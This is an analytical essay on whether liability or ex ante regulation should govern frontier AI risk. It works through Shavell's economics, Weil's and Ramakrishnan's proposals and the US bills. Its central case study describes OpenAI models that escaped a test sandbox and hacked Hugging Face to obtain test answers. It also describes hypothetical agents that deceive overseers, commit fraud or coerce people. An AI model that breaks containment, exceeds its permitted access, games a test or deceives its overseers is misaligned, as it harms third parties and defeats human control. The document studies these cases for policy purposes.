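# Liability versus ex ante regulation as tools for governing AI risk

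## What lawsuits and safety rules do, and when economists prefer each

Liability and ex ante regulation are two of the main legal tools governments use to control dangerous activities. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which courts enforce through lawsuits after the harm occurs. Ex ante regulation means safety requirements, such as licences, standards, audits and reporting duties, that public authorities set and enforce before harm occurs. Most hazardous industries face both. In AI policy, people disagree about how much to rely on each for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and for deployers, the businesses and people who use those models.

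An incident from July 2026 can be used to compare the two tools. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could hack. As OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July, the models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had told them to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had announced the intrusion five days earlier, when the company did not yet know whose AI had attacked it. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

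Before the test, a court could do almost nothing, because nobody had suffered harm and so nobody had a claim for damages. Liability could work only through OpenAI's expectation of having to pay if something went wrong. A regulator with the right powers could have demanded a description of the test environment, sent an expert to check it, or forbidden the test until the company fixed the weaknesses. After the event, a court can make OpenAI compensate Hugging Face if Hugging Face sues. A regulator can require a report, investigate, impose a fine and suspend further tests.

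### The parts of a tort claim

Tort law is the body of law, mostly the work of courts, under which people sue for injuries outside contract. Its most common claim is negligence, which is liability only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The person suing has to prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant had to act with reasonable care toward people whom careless conduct could foreseeably hurt.
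- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is not too remote.
- Damage: the claimant suffered an actual loss. A near miss gives nobody a negligence claim, however reckless the conduct behind it.

If Hugging Face sued, it could easily show that it suffered a loss and that OpenAI's models did the hacking, since OpenAI has acknowledged both. Breach would be harder to prove, because no court has yet decided what reasonable care requires of a company that tests a model's hacking skills. In AFP's news report *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), the law professor Matthew Tokson called the standard "a bit unwritten", since no agent had ever broken out and hacked other people before. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, told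 AFP that OpenAI could rely on that lack of precedent but later defendants could not. It is much easier to prove that a company should have foreseen an accident if a similar one has already happened.

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself took every care. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston, quoted by AFP, notes that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, "at least for now". Someone harmed by an AI agent therefore has to show that the company itself was at fault.

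Strict liability removes that burden by making defendants liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were, so the claimant does not have to prove breach. In *liability for accidents*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of the subject, Shavell (2008) describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as mainly a rule for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Calo doubts that courts will add AI to those activities under current law. He said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs still plead both theories. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, its ten counts included negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site.

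Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. The defect may be in how one item was made, in the design of the whole product line, or in the warnings. American courts tend to apply strict liability to manufacturing defects and to judge designs and warnings by tests closer to negligence. These rules fit a consumer chatbot better than the Hugging Face incident, where one of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

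Ordinary damages are meant to compensate victims for their losses. Punitive damages exceed the loss in order to punish or deter, and courts generally reserve them for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. Economists have a different reason for wanting damages above the loss, shown in the calculation below.

### What regulators can do

A regulator can act even if nobody has been harmed. A licensing or approval requirement makes an activity illegal until an authority agrees to it, as with new drugs. Standards specify what a company must do or achieve, such as ensuring that a test environment has no route to the internet. In an audit, an examiner, preferably from outside the company, checks whether it complies with the standard or its own policy. Incident reporting duties require companies to tell the authority about failures, and can cover failures that hurt nobody. Fines punish a breach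 of the rules whether or not harm followed, and the money goes to the state. A stop order requires a company to suspend a test or withdraw a product.

Each of these requires someone to define in advance what the rule covers, and the July incident immediately tested one such definition. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three states define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that this definition arguably did not cover the breach. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".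 The paper points out that a company often cannot know whether this condition is met until someone has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

OpenAI did report the incident to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of the most powerful models. But LawAI's commentary *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the duty to report rested on the Commission's non-binding interpretation of "serious incident". LawAI, a legal research institute, has since recommended that California make certain observable events reportable whether or not they cause harm, including when a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out an autonomous cyberattack. The state government has already ordered its officials to propose a new definition.

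A court can judge events that no legislator foresaw, because it asks afterwards whether the conduct was reasonable, but someone has to bring the case. Hugging Face's chief executive said in the summer that the company would not take legal action for the time being. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, arguing that its testing endangers the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights the whole public shares. He wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from them. He also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and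 other incidents*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

This suit combines features of both tools. Like liability, it comes after the event and depends on a judge, but a public official brings it and asks for something like a stop order with a fine.

### Externality and Shavell's four determinants

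Economists see both tools as answers to the problem of negative externalities, which are costs an activity imposes on outsiders without compensating them. OpenAI stood to gain whatever it learned from the test, while Hugging Face had to clean up afterward. A company that counts only its own costs will spend too little on preventing such losses. The California Attorney General's press release on the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), makes the same complaint in political language, arguing that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

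Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, describes society's goal as minimizing x + p(x)h, where x is what a firm spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm an accident does. Under strict liability the firm pays both parts of that sum, so the level of care that is cheapest for the firm is also best for society. Negligence leads to the same level of care. The court requires the level that minimizes the sum, and the firm chooses exactly that level because less would make it liable and more would bring it no benefit. Shavell notes that under strict liability the court needs only to observe the harm. Under negligence it must also determine the right level of care and how much care the firm took, and if it gets either wrong, firms may take too much care or too little.

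There is a case for safety regulation because liability does not always work this well. Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, still the usual starting point for comparing the two, set out four factors that determine when liability works well.

One factor is knowledge. The firm usually knows more than a public authority about its activity, the dangers in it and the cost of reducing them. This favours liability, which leaves the decision with the firm, while a regulator with poorer information will demand too much of some firms and too little of others. A public agency may know more when a risk takes expensive research to understand, because no single firm has much reason to pay for that research. In AI, the companies still know more. Arnold and Llerena describe a major gap between what developers and governments understand about the technology, and they want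 mandatory reports to narrow it. Liability also draws on what victims know, since they are often the first to notice harm. Hugging Face, for example, detected the intrusion itself and went to law enforcement.

Firms' limited ability to pay, by contrast, is a reason to prefer regulation. A firm cannot lose more than it has, so once the possible harm exceeds its assets, the threat of damages stops growing and the firm takes too little care. A regulator can require precautions whatever the firm is worth.

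The chance that an injurer will escape suit also favours regulation. Victims may be unable to tell who hurt them or to prove it, or each may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Even Hugging Face, a technically expert company, learned whose agents were responsible for the July incident only when OpenAI, one of the best-known firms in the world, came forward. *The Agents are Escaping*, a newsletter essay from Free Systems, predicts that there will soon be cases in which the agent does not come from a major model company. A victim who knows whom to sue may still decide against it. Shavell explains that this decision can be wrong for society because the victim compares its own costs with the money it would recover, while the social value of the suit comes from the care that other firms take afterwards.

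The last determinant, administrative cost, favours liability, because lawsuits cost money only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to be paid every year. But this advantage is limited because lawsuits are very expensive. By the estimates Shavell cites, legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Two determinants thus favor liability and two favor regulation, and Shavell concluded in 1984 that a complete system would use both, in proportions that depend on the hazard. In everyday accidents, the people responsible can pay damages, are easy to identify and know the local circumstances, so liability works tolerably well. Many victims of pollution never learn who harmed them, so the case for regulation is much stronger there.

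### A worked example

Suppose a developer can add a safety check to a test. The check costs 10 and cuts the chance of a loss of 200 from 10% to 2%. This lowers expected harm, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, from 20 to 4. Adding the check reduces expected harm by 16 and costs 10, so it leaves society better off by 6.

With no law, the firm would spend 10 on the check and get nothing back, so it leaves the check out. Under strict liability, if every victim sues and recovers in full, the firm's average cost is 20 without the check and 14 with it (10 for the check and 4 in damages), so it adds the check.

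If only half of the victims sue, average damages fall to 10 without the check and 2 with it. The check then saves the firm 8 but still costs 10, so the firm drops it, even though the danger is the same as before. A court could correct this by awarding more than the loss. Under Shavell's formula, damages should equal the harm divided by q, the fraction of cases in which an injurer has to pay. Here q is one half, so damages double to 400 and the check again saves the firm 16. This is the economist's case for punitive damages, and it does not depend on how wicked the defendant was. It works only if the court knows roughly how many injurers escape paying and the firm can pay the larger sum.

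Negligence works slightly better when some victims don't sue. A firm that adds the check owes nothing even if an accident follows, so the check saves it the full 10 it would expect to pay in damages. The firm is indifferent if exactly half of victims sue, and it drops the check under negligence too if fewer do.

A regulator could require the check, and then the number of lawsuits would not matter. But a uniform rule would also apply to a second firm whose different set-up raises the cost of the check to 25. The benefit there is still 16, so requiring the check wastes 9. The table shows the total cost to society with one firm of each type, counting both spending on the check and the expected harm that remains.

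| Regime | Firm whose check costs 10 | Firm whose check costs 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Strict liability, all victims sue | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| Strict liability, half of victims sue | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rule that every firm must add the check | 14 | 29 | 43 |

Full liability gives the best result because each firm compares the check with its own costs. The uniform rule does worse here than having no law, but that depends on the mix of firms. With two low-cost firms for every high-cost one, the rule would do 3 better than liability that only half of victims enforce. A regulator who knew each firm's costs could exempt the second firm and match the result of full liability, apart from the expense of learning those costs.

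Negligence can also lead firms to run too many tests. In the same example, each test carries an expected harm of 4 even with the check in place. A careful firm pays for that harm under strict liability, so a test costs it 14, but under negligence it pays only 10. A developer that gains 12 from a test will therefore run it under negligence, although the test costs society 14. Courts judge how carefully a firm acts but seldom consider how much of the activity it should engage in, and Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that is hard to include in a negligence standard. The problem grows with the harm that remains after all reasonable care, so it is a strong argument for strict liability if frontier AI stays dangerous even when developers are careful.

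### The cost of checking

In a later paper on enforcement cost alone, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) starts from the observation that a regulator checks conduct whether or not harm has occurred, while a court in a negligence case checks it only after harm.

Shavell's example is a restaurant that can install sprinklers for $2,000. A fire does $100,000 of damage, and sprinklers cut the risk of one from 4% to 1%, which saves $3,000 in expected harm. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500. To keep the comparison fair, he assumes that inspectors and courts spend the same amount on a check and never make mistakes. If the regulator inspects every restaurant, enforcement costs $500 per restaurant. Under negligence, the restaurant also installs sprinklers, because it would otherwise face $4,000 in expected damages.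 Courts then check only the 1% of restaurants that still have fires, so enforcement costs an average of $5 per restaurant. Since the sprinklers' net benefit is $1,000, regulation is worth having only if a check costs less than $1,000, while negligence is worth having as long as a check costs less than $100,000.

Random inspection narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the highest possible fine were also $100,000, an inspector would have to visit at least 2 in every 100 restaurants to make sprinklers the cheaper choice, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant. A gap remains because sprinklers reduce the number of fires, and therefore trials, but not the number of inspections the regulator needs to make restaurants comply.

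Courts can therefore investigate in more detail than regulators. After a fire, a judge can examine the wiring, the staff's training and what the owner knew more closely than any fire code could for every restaurant in a city. Shavell gives this as a reason why negligence trials are more thorough than inspections. An inquiry into how a developer designed one particular test, who approved it and what warnings they had seen would also be expensive, but holding it once would cost far less than repeating it for every test that every developer runs.

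As Shavell acknowledges, the model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that injurers can pay, that a suit follows every harm and that the accident does not destroy the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence survived at least on the victim's side, and the company reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. But contrary to the model's assumption, the company has so far chosen not to sue. The saving from relying on lawsuits also depends on never examining conduct that happened to do no harm. Smalley reports that California's complaint alleges OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents on more than 80 occasions during testing. A court would never examine the occasions that hurt nobody in a negligence case, while an inspection or a reporting duty could cover them all.

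## The case for relying mainly on liability

Gabriel Weil, a Houston law professor, argues that liability should be the main tool for governing AI, with regulation filling the gaps. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate. He thinks existing law is inadequate for this role, and wants strict liability for the most advanced systems and punitive damages that also charge a company for catastrophes it risked but did not cause. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, was still calling for changes to the law three months after the Hugging Face break-in.

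### Weil's reasons

Weil starts from the externality that risky AI creates. The textbook answer to carbon emissions is a tax, because carbon dioxide is easy to measure but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks AI is the reverse. Nobody can measure how much danger one more training run adds, so governments wouldn't know how much to tax it, but victims will often be able to trace an injury to a particular system and the company behind it. The July incident only partly supports him, since Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it when OpenAI came forward.

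Weil's main argument, which he made in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), is that liability works even if the government does not know which steps would make a system safe. He doubts that anyone knows this yet, but he thinks the leading AI companies are closest to finding out and wants them to have a reason to look. A company that expects to pay for accidents gains from any precaution that prevents them cheaply, whether or not a regulator has heard of it. It might change the system's design, fund research into how models work internally, or use a model inside the company for longer before selling it. Under a detailed safety rule, the company would have little reason to do more than the rule requires.

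Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that legislators can adopt liability without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Safety rules cost money from the day they take effect, so legislators have to agree that the danger justifies the cost, and AI experts disagree too much to help them. A developer who thinks its model is harmless and a critic who expects disaster can both accept a rule that developers pay for the harm they cause, because the developer should expect to pay little and the critic should expect the developer to pay a lot.

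That article was a reply to Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas who supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, partly because he feared a patchwork of state liability rules. Weil answered that strict liability sets no specific requirements for companies to comply with, so they have the same incentive in every state to make their systems safe enough to be worth the damages they may have to pay. The damages could still vary a lot between states.

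Weil told AXRP that some specific regulatory requirements may be worthwhile, provided they do not displace lawsuits. He also accepts that tort law cannot deal with election interference or with the pressure that one company's open release puts on its rivals to hurry.

### Why Weil wants strict liability

Courts in negligence cases ask a narrow question, as Weil illustrates with an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Under strict liability the driver pays for the injuries from every trip, which gives him a reason to drive less and buy a smaller car, as well as to drive carefully.

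Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it. Yet the decision to build the system may matter more. He told the AXRP podcast that if a company thinks a release carries a one in a million chance of human extinction, it should wait six months for better tools. With eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. But no court would call the release negligent if every other company was releasing similar models with similar safeguards.

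Strict liability also gives companies a reason to invent better safeguards. Under a negligence rule, a company that uses established safeguards owes nothing, so developing a new one would not reduce the damages it pays.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which tort law already treats as "abnormally dangerous", meaning uncommon and very risky to others even in careful hands. A judge decides whether an activity belongs in this category. Courts developed it for physical harm, so a victim with purely financial losses, such as the cost of cleaning up after a hack, would probably need a statute to recover them.

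Legislators could also impose strict liability by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm on the ground that their work is ultra-hazardous.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School was one of the three writers Weil was answering in 2024. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* in 2026, defends at length negligence as the main basis for suing the makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

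One of his reasons is that risky activities can also benefit outsiders. Suppose a new model would bring society benefits worth 100, of which the developer can capture only 20 in revenue, and would cause harm worth 30 that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose 10 by releasing the model and so would withhold it, even though the release would leave society 70 better off. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing and would release it.

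Weil replies that governments should reward outside benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than by excusing companies from paying for harm. Congress already spends billions on such subsidies. But to set a subsidy at the right level, officials would have to estimate the benefits of each kind of AI, and Weil's case against regulation rests on doubts about whether they can make such estimates. The argument therefore depends partly on how much of AI's value developers fail to capture, which nobody has measured well.

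Ramakrishnan wants to change negligence law. He would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries if a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. He would also borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model does something very like a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

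Weil gives an example of what this would change. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. Under current law, the victims would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, which they may not be able to do.

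Under Ramakrishnan's version of negligence, the victims would show that the agent behaved like a fraudster. A jury would then hear the case but could still find that the developer had been careful enough and owed nothing.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases like this. The victims would need to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay, however careful it had been. Many torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and an AI system may have no mental states, so the bill presumes that the system had whatever state of mind a court would infer from the same conduct in a human, unless the defendant rebuts that presumption.

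When an AI system acts like a criminal, the two professors' positions are closer than "negligence" and "strict liability" suggest, since neither would require the victim to identify a particular mistake. They disagree about whether a developer should escape liability by proving it took care, and they disagree more about what is needed besides liability. Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. He thinks ex ante regulation is urgent.

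### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability does not help if the harm is so large that the company cannot pay, or if no working courts remain to make it pay. Weil therefore proposes collecting the money earlier. When an AI system causes an accident that people survive and can sue over, and the accident suggests that much worse could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk.

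Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

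The difficulty is that such an accident might not have happened, and then the company would have paid nothing for the risk it took. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil says that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. To achieve this, his formula sets a plaintiff's punitive damages at

N × (c ÷ C) × (e ÷ E)

where N is the expected uninsurable harm, c is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and C is the total of ordinary damages the company should have expected to pay, weighted by probability. The elasticity e measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injuries also halve the catastrophic risk, e is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, e is 0.2. E is the average elasticity across all the injuries the company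 might have to pay for.

With only one possible accident, e and E are equal. If the accident has probability p, then C is p times c, and the formula reduces to N ÷ p. If the expected uninsurable loss is $100 million and the chance of a compensable accident is 1 in 10, the extra award is $1 billion. At 1 in 1,000 it is $100 billion. (By the same reasoning, the $2 billion in the trial example is enough only if an accident of that kind was certain to happen.)

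Awards of that size soon exceed what anyone can pay. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. The table shows the average punitive damages a company would pay, both if it could pay any award and if it could pay at most $10 billion.

| Chance of a compensable accident | Extra award if it happens | Average payment, no limit | Average payment, $10 billion limit |
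|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $100 million | $10 million |

The scheme therefore depends on smaller accidents being fairly common before any catastrophe. If a catastrophe is likely to come without such warnings, or if a company's leaders believe it will, the threat of punitive damages has little effect on them. Weil acknowledges this limit but sees no strong reason to think that warnings will be rare.

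Critics also worry that companies would learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a cheap filter makes visible accidents ten times rarer but catastrophe no less likely. If it lowers the chance of an accident from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the company saves nothing on average in punitive damages, because the award for each accident becomes ten times larger. The formula therefore removes the financial reward for such a filter in that range, provided juries can tell how unlikely the accident was. But if the award has already reached the company's $10 billion limit at 1 in 100, it can't grow any further, and lowering the chance to 1 in 1,000 saves the company $90 million on average.

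Weil replies that the largest awards would go to victims of accidents whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely, such as accidents caused by a system deceiving its overseers. A company could then most reduce the damages it owes by fixing the deception. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to judge how a hypothetical safety measure would have affected a hypothetical disaster.

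Weil's punitive damages also bring back the disagreement that liability was supposed to avoid. They depend on how likely something much worse was, whereas ordinary damages depend on what happened to the victim. If one expert in the trial case says 0.2% and another says 0.002%, the total award is either $2 billion or $20 million. Weil points out that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate when they decide how strict to be, and they make it before a failure has revealed anything about the system. He told AXRP that juries don't need to be accurate either, as long as their errors don't lean consistently in one direction. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but Weil has to give up part of the claim that liability works without agreement about the risk.

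Warnings seem to have been common in 2026, judging by California's complaint against OpenAI. But punitive damages large enough to make up for their rarity still require a victim to sue, and Hugging Face has so far chosen not to.

American courts could not easily adopt the proposal today. They generally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the ordinary damages, such as the multiple of 200 in the trial example. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but prefers legislation, because companies will take more care only if they know the rules before the first case. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also proposes compulsory liability insurance and an AI safety fund that would receive part of the punitive damages.

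### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would clarify the terms for suing AI developers, and the Trump administration has also embraced liability, as Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). The proposals set very different standards.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by Hawley's office, compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. The bill treats AI systems as products and lets claimants sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, careless instructions or warnings, a broken express promise about the product, and a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Only the last is strict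 liability in the usual sense, and it applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

The claimant still has to prove a defect, which Weil's approach would not require. For careless design, the claimant normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The bill makes defects easier to prove by treating "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design and by letting a court infer a defect from the incident itself if such incidents ordinarily result from defects. That inference resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants in negligence law. The bill also counts financial loss and emotional distress as harm.

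*Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm Leake & Andersson, traces part of the bill's wording to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislatures. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 contains a similar set of claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

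Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to her announcement on Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm. A developer would be liable to them even if it had taken reasonable care, which brings the draft closer to Weil's position than the AI LEAD Act is.

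Hawley has also introduced a bill on AI agents with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy. It would make both developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Announcing the plan, Hawley said developers would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness means, roughly, ignoring a known serious danger, and it is harder to prove than negligence. A victim who proved it would also meet the usual condition for punitive damages. At Hawley's hearing on the subject, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers.

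| Approach | What the claimant must show | Does a careful developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence today | A particular failure to take reasonable care | No |
| Ramakrishnan's negligence | Conduct by the model much like a serious human wrong, or a clear safety failure | Not if the jury finds it was careful |
| Weil's strict liability | Harm from an abnormally dangerous AI activity | Yes |
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | Yes, for a dangerous defect or broken promise |
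| CLAIM Act draft | Harm to a third party from the developer's agent | Yes |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Reckless design, as Hawley announced it | No |

Under the CLAIM Act draft, a victim like Hugging Face could recover without any inquiry into how OpenAI had set up the test, but under the Hawley-Murphy bill it would need evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. The strict liability in the AI LEAD Act depends on the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", so it would be hard to apply to the unreleased prototype that took part in the break-in.

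## The case for relying mainly on regulation

Weil, who ranks liability above regulation, was responding to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). In that paper, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung conclude that if policymakers had to choose between regulation and tort law for frontier AI, they should probably choose regulation. They still want lawsuits to fill the gap until a regulator exists and to support the regulator after that.

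One of the cases they imagined in 2024 resembles the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers assessing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The three think a court could find the company negligent, but only after the damage was done.

### Where lawsuits fall short

A victim has to connect the injury to a particular model, and then to something the developer did. If a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Other companies may also have modified or hosted the model, and each can blame the others. Weil's more hopeful view of tracing probably fits some harms better than others. When a business's own AI agent deletes its records, the business knows which system to investigate, while a fraud victim often doesn't.

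Damages also deter less when the harm is larger than the company can pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair or bad for society. Weil proposes punitive damages to solve this problem, so the dispute depends on whether smaller accidents will happen before the very large ones. He agrees with van der Merwe and colleagues that tort law cannot deal with election interference.

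Courts are slow as well. A claim can take several years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before a judge can clarify the law. Weil accepts that judge-made law may move too slowly for AI. This is one reason he prefers legislation, but it means his plan depends on legislators too.

Another objection to liability is that companies can misjudge the risks of their own models. Suppose five companies could each release an equally dangerous model. Each would earn 20 from the release, and the true expected harm is 30, so none should go ahead. Their own estimates of the harm are 15, 25, 30, 35 and 45. Under strict liability, only the company that estimated 15 releases its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, the tendency of auctions to go to whoever overestimates the prize most. A rule that requires certain precautions from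 every company does not depend on what each company believes about its model's risks.

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities, so that a more cautious party judges the risk. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer sold it an affordable policy or its investors put up enough capital instead. The insurer would in effect be issuing licences, and Weil admits that the proposal is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation.

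It is doubtful that insurers could do that job. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the size of the risk is very uncertain, that insurers usually cap what they will pay, and that some scholars think insurers have less influence over their customers' behaviour than people assume. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have both studied cyber insurance, draw on the experience of cybersecurity in doubting that liability and insurance can do much for AI safety. An insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one has no basis for charging the careful one less. It can only raise the price for everyone or exclude the worst losses from the policy.

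Judges and juries may also lack the technical knowledge to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. They can hear from experts, but many of the leading experts have close professional and social ties to the companies. Weil replies that courts would not have to decide this under strict liability, but the punitive damages he proposes would require them to assess the risk of catastrophe, which is harder.

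### What a regulator can do before anyone is hurt

A regulator can require a company to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, even if nobody has used the model for that. If the results are bad, the regulator can forbid the release. A court could order the same only if somebody brought a case like California's against OpenAI and proved that the conduct was unlawful.

A regulator can also act for people who cannot sue. The victims of a future pandemic have no claim today, and many would not be alive to bring one afterwards. An agency can consider their lives when it decides whether to allow the release of an AI system, although the pressure on it comes only from companies and voters that exist now.

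Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that when companies compete, one company's irresponsible practices could have a "contagion effect" and weaken the others' reasons to be careful. For example, two developers might each choose between releasing a model immediately and testing it for some months first. The table shows what a developer earns before it pays any damages.

| Developer's choice | Rival releases at once | Rival tests first |
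|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 100 | 130 |
| Test first | 60 | 95 |

Suppose two rival developers each decide whether to test before release, and each untested release causes expected harm of 50 to outsiders, which testing would prevent. If developers have to pay for all of that harm, each earns more by testing, whether its rival skips testing (60 against 50) or tests (95 against 80). If victims recover only half, each earns more by releasing at once, whether its rival skips testing (75 against 60) or tests (105 against 95). Both companies then skip the tests and earn 75 each, although they would earn 95 each if both tested. A rule requiring both to test would therefore make the public safer and increase both companies' earnings.

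Competition therefore strengthens the case for regulation only if liability is weak. People who favour regulation think liability is weak, for the reasons above. In September 2026, leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). One would expect such a call from companies in a race that none of them can safely leave on its own, though companies can have other reasons for wanting rules.

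Weil agrees that liability may not stop AI developers from racing each other. He suggests international coordination and antitrust exemptions that could let competitors agree to slow down. An American regulator would have a similar problem, because its rules would not bind a developer that trains and sells its models abroad.

### Licences, approvals and powers to block

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that licences could cover both the development and the deployment of especially dangerous systems. The regulator must decide whether to license training before there is a model to test, so it has to rely on the company's plans, security and record. Approval after testing gives the regulator much better evidence, but by then the company has the model, and its staff can use it or spies can steal it. A lighter design requires companies to report what they are doing and lets the government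 step in.

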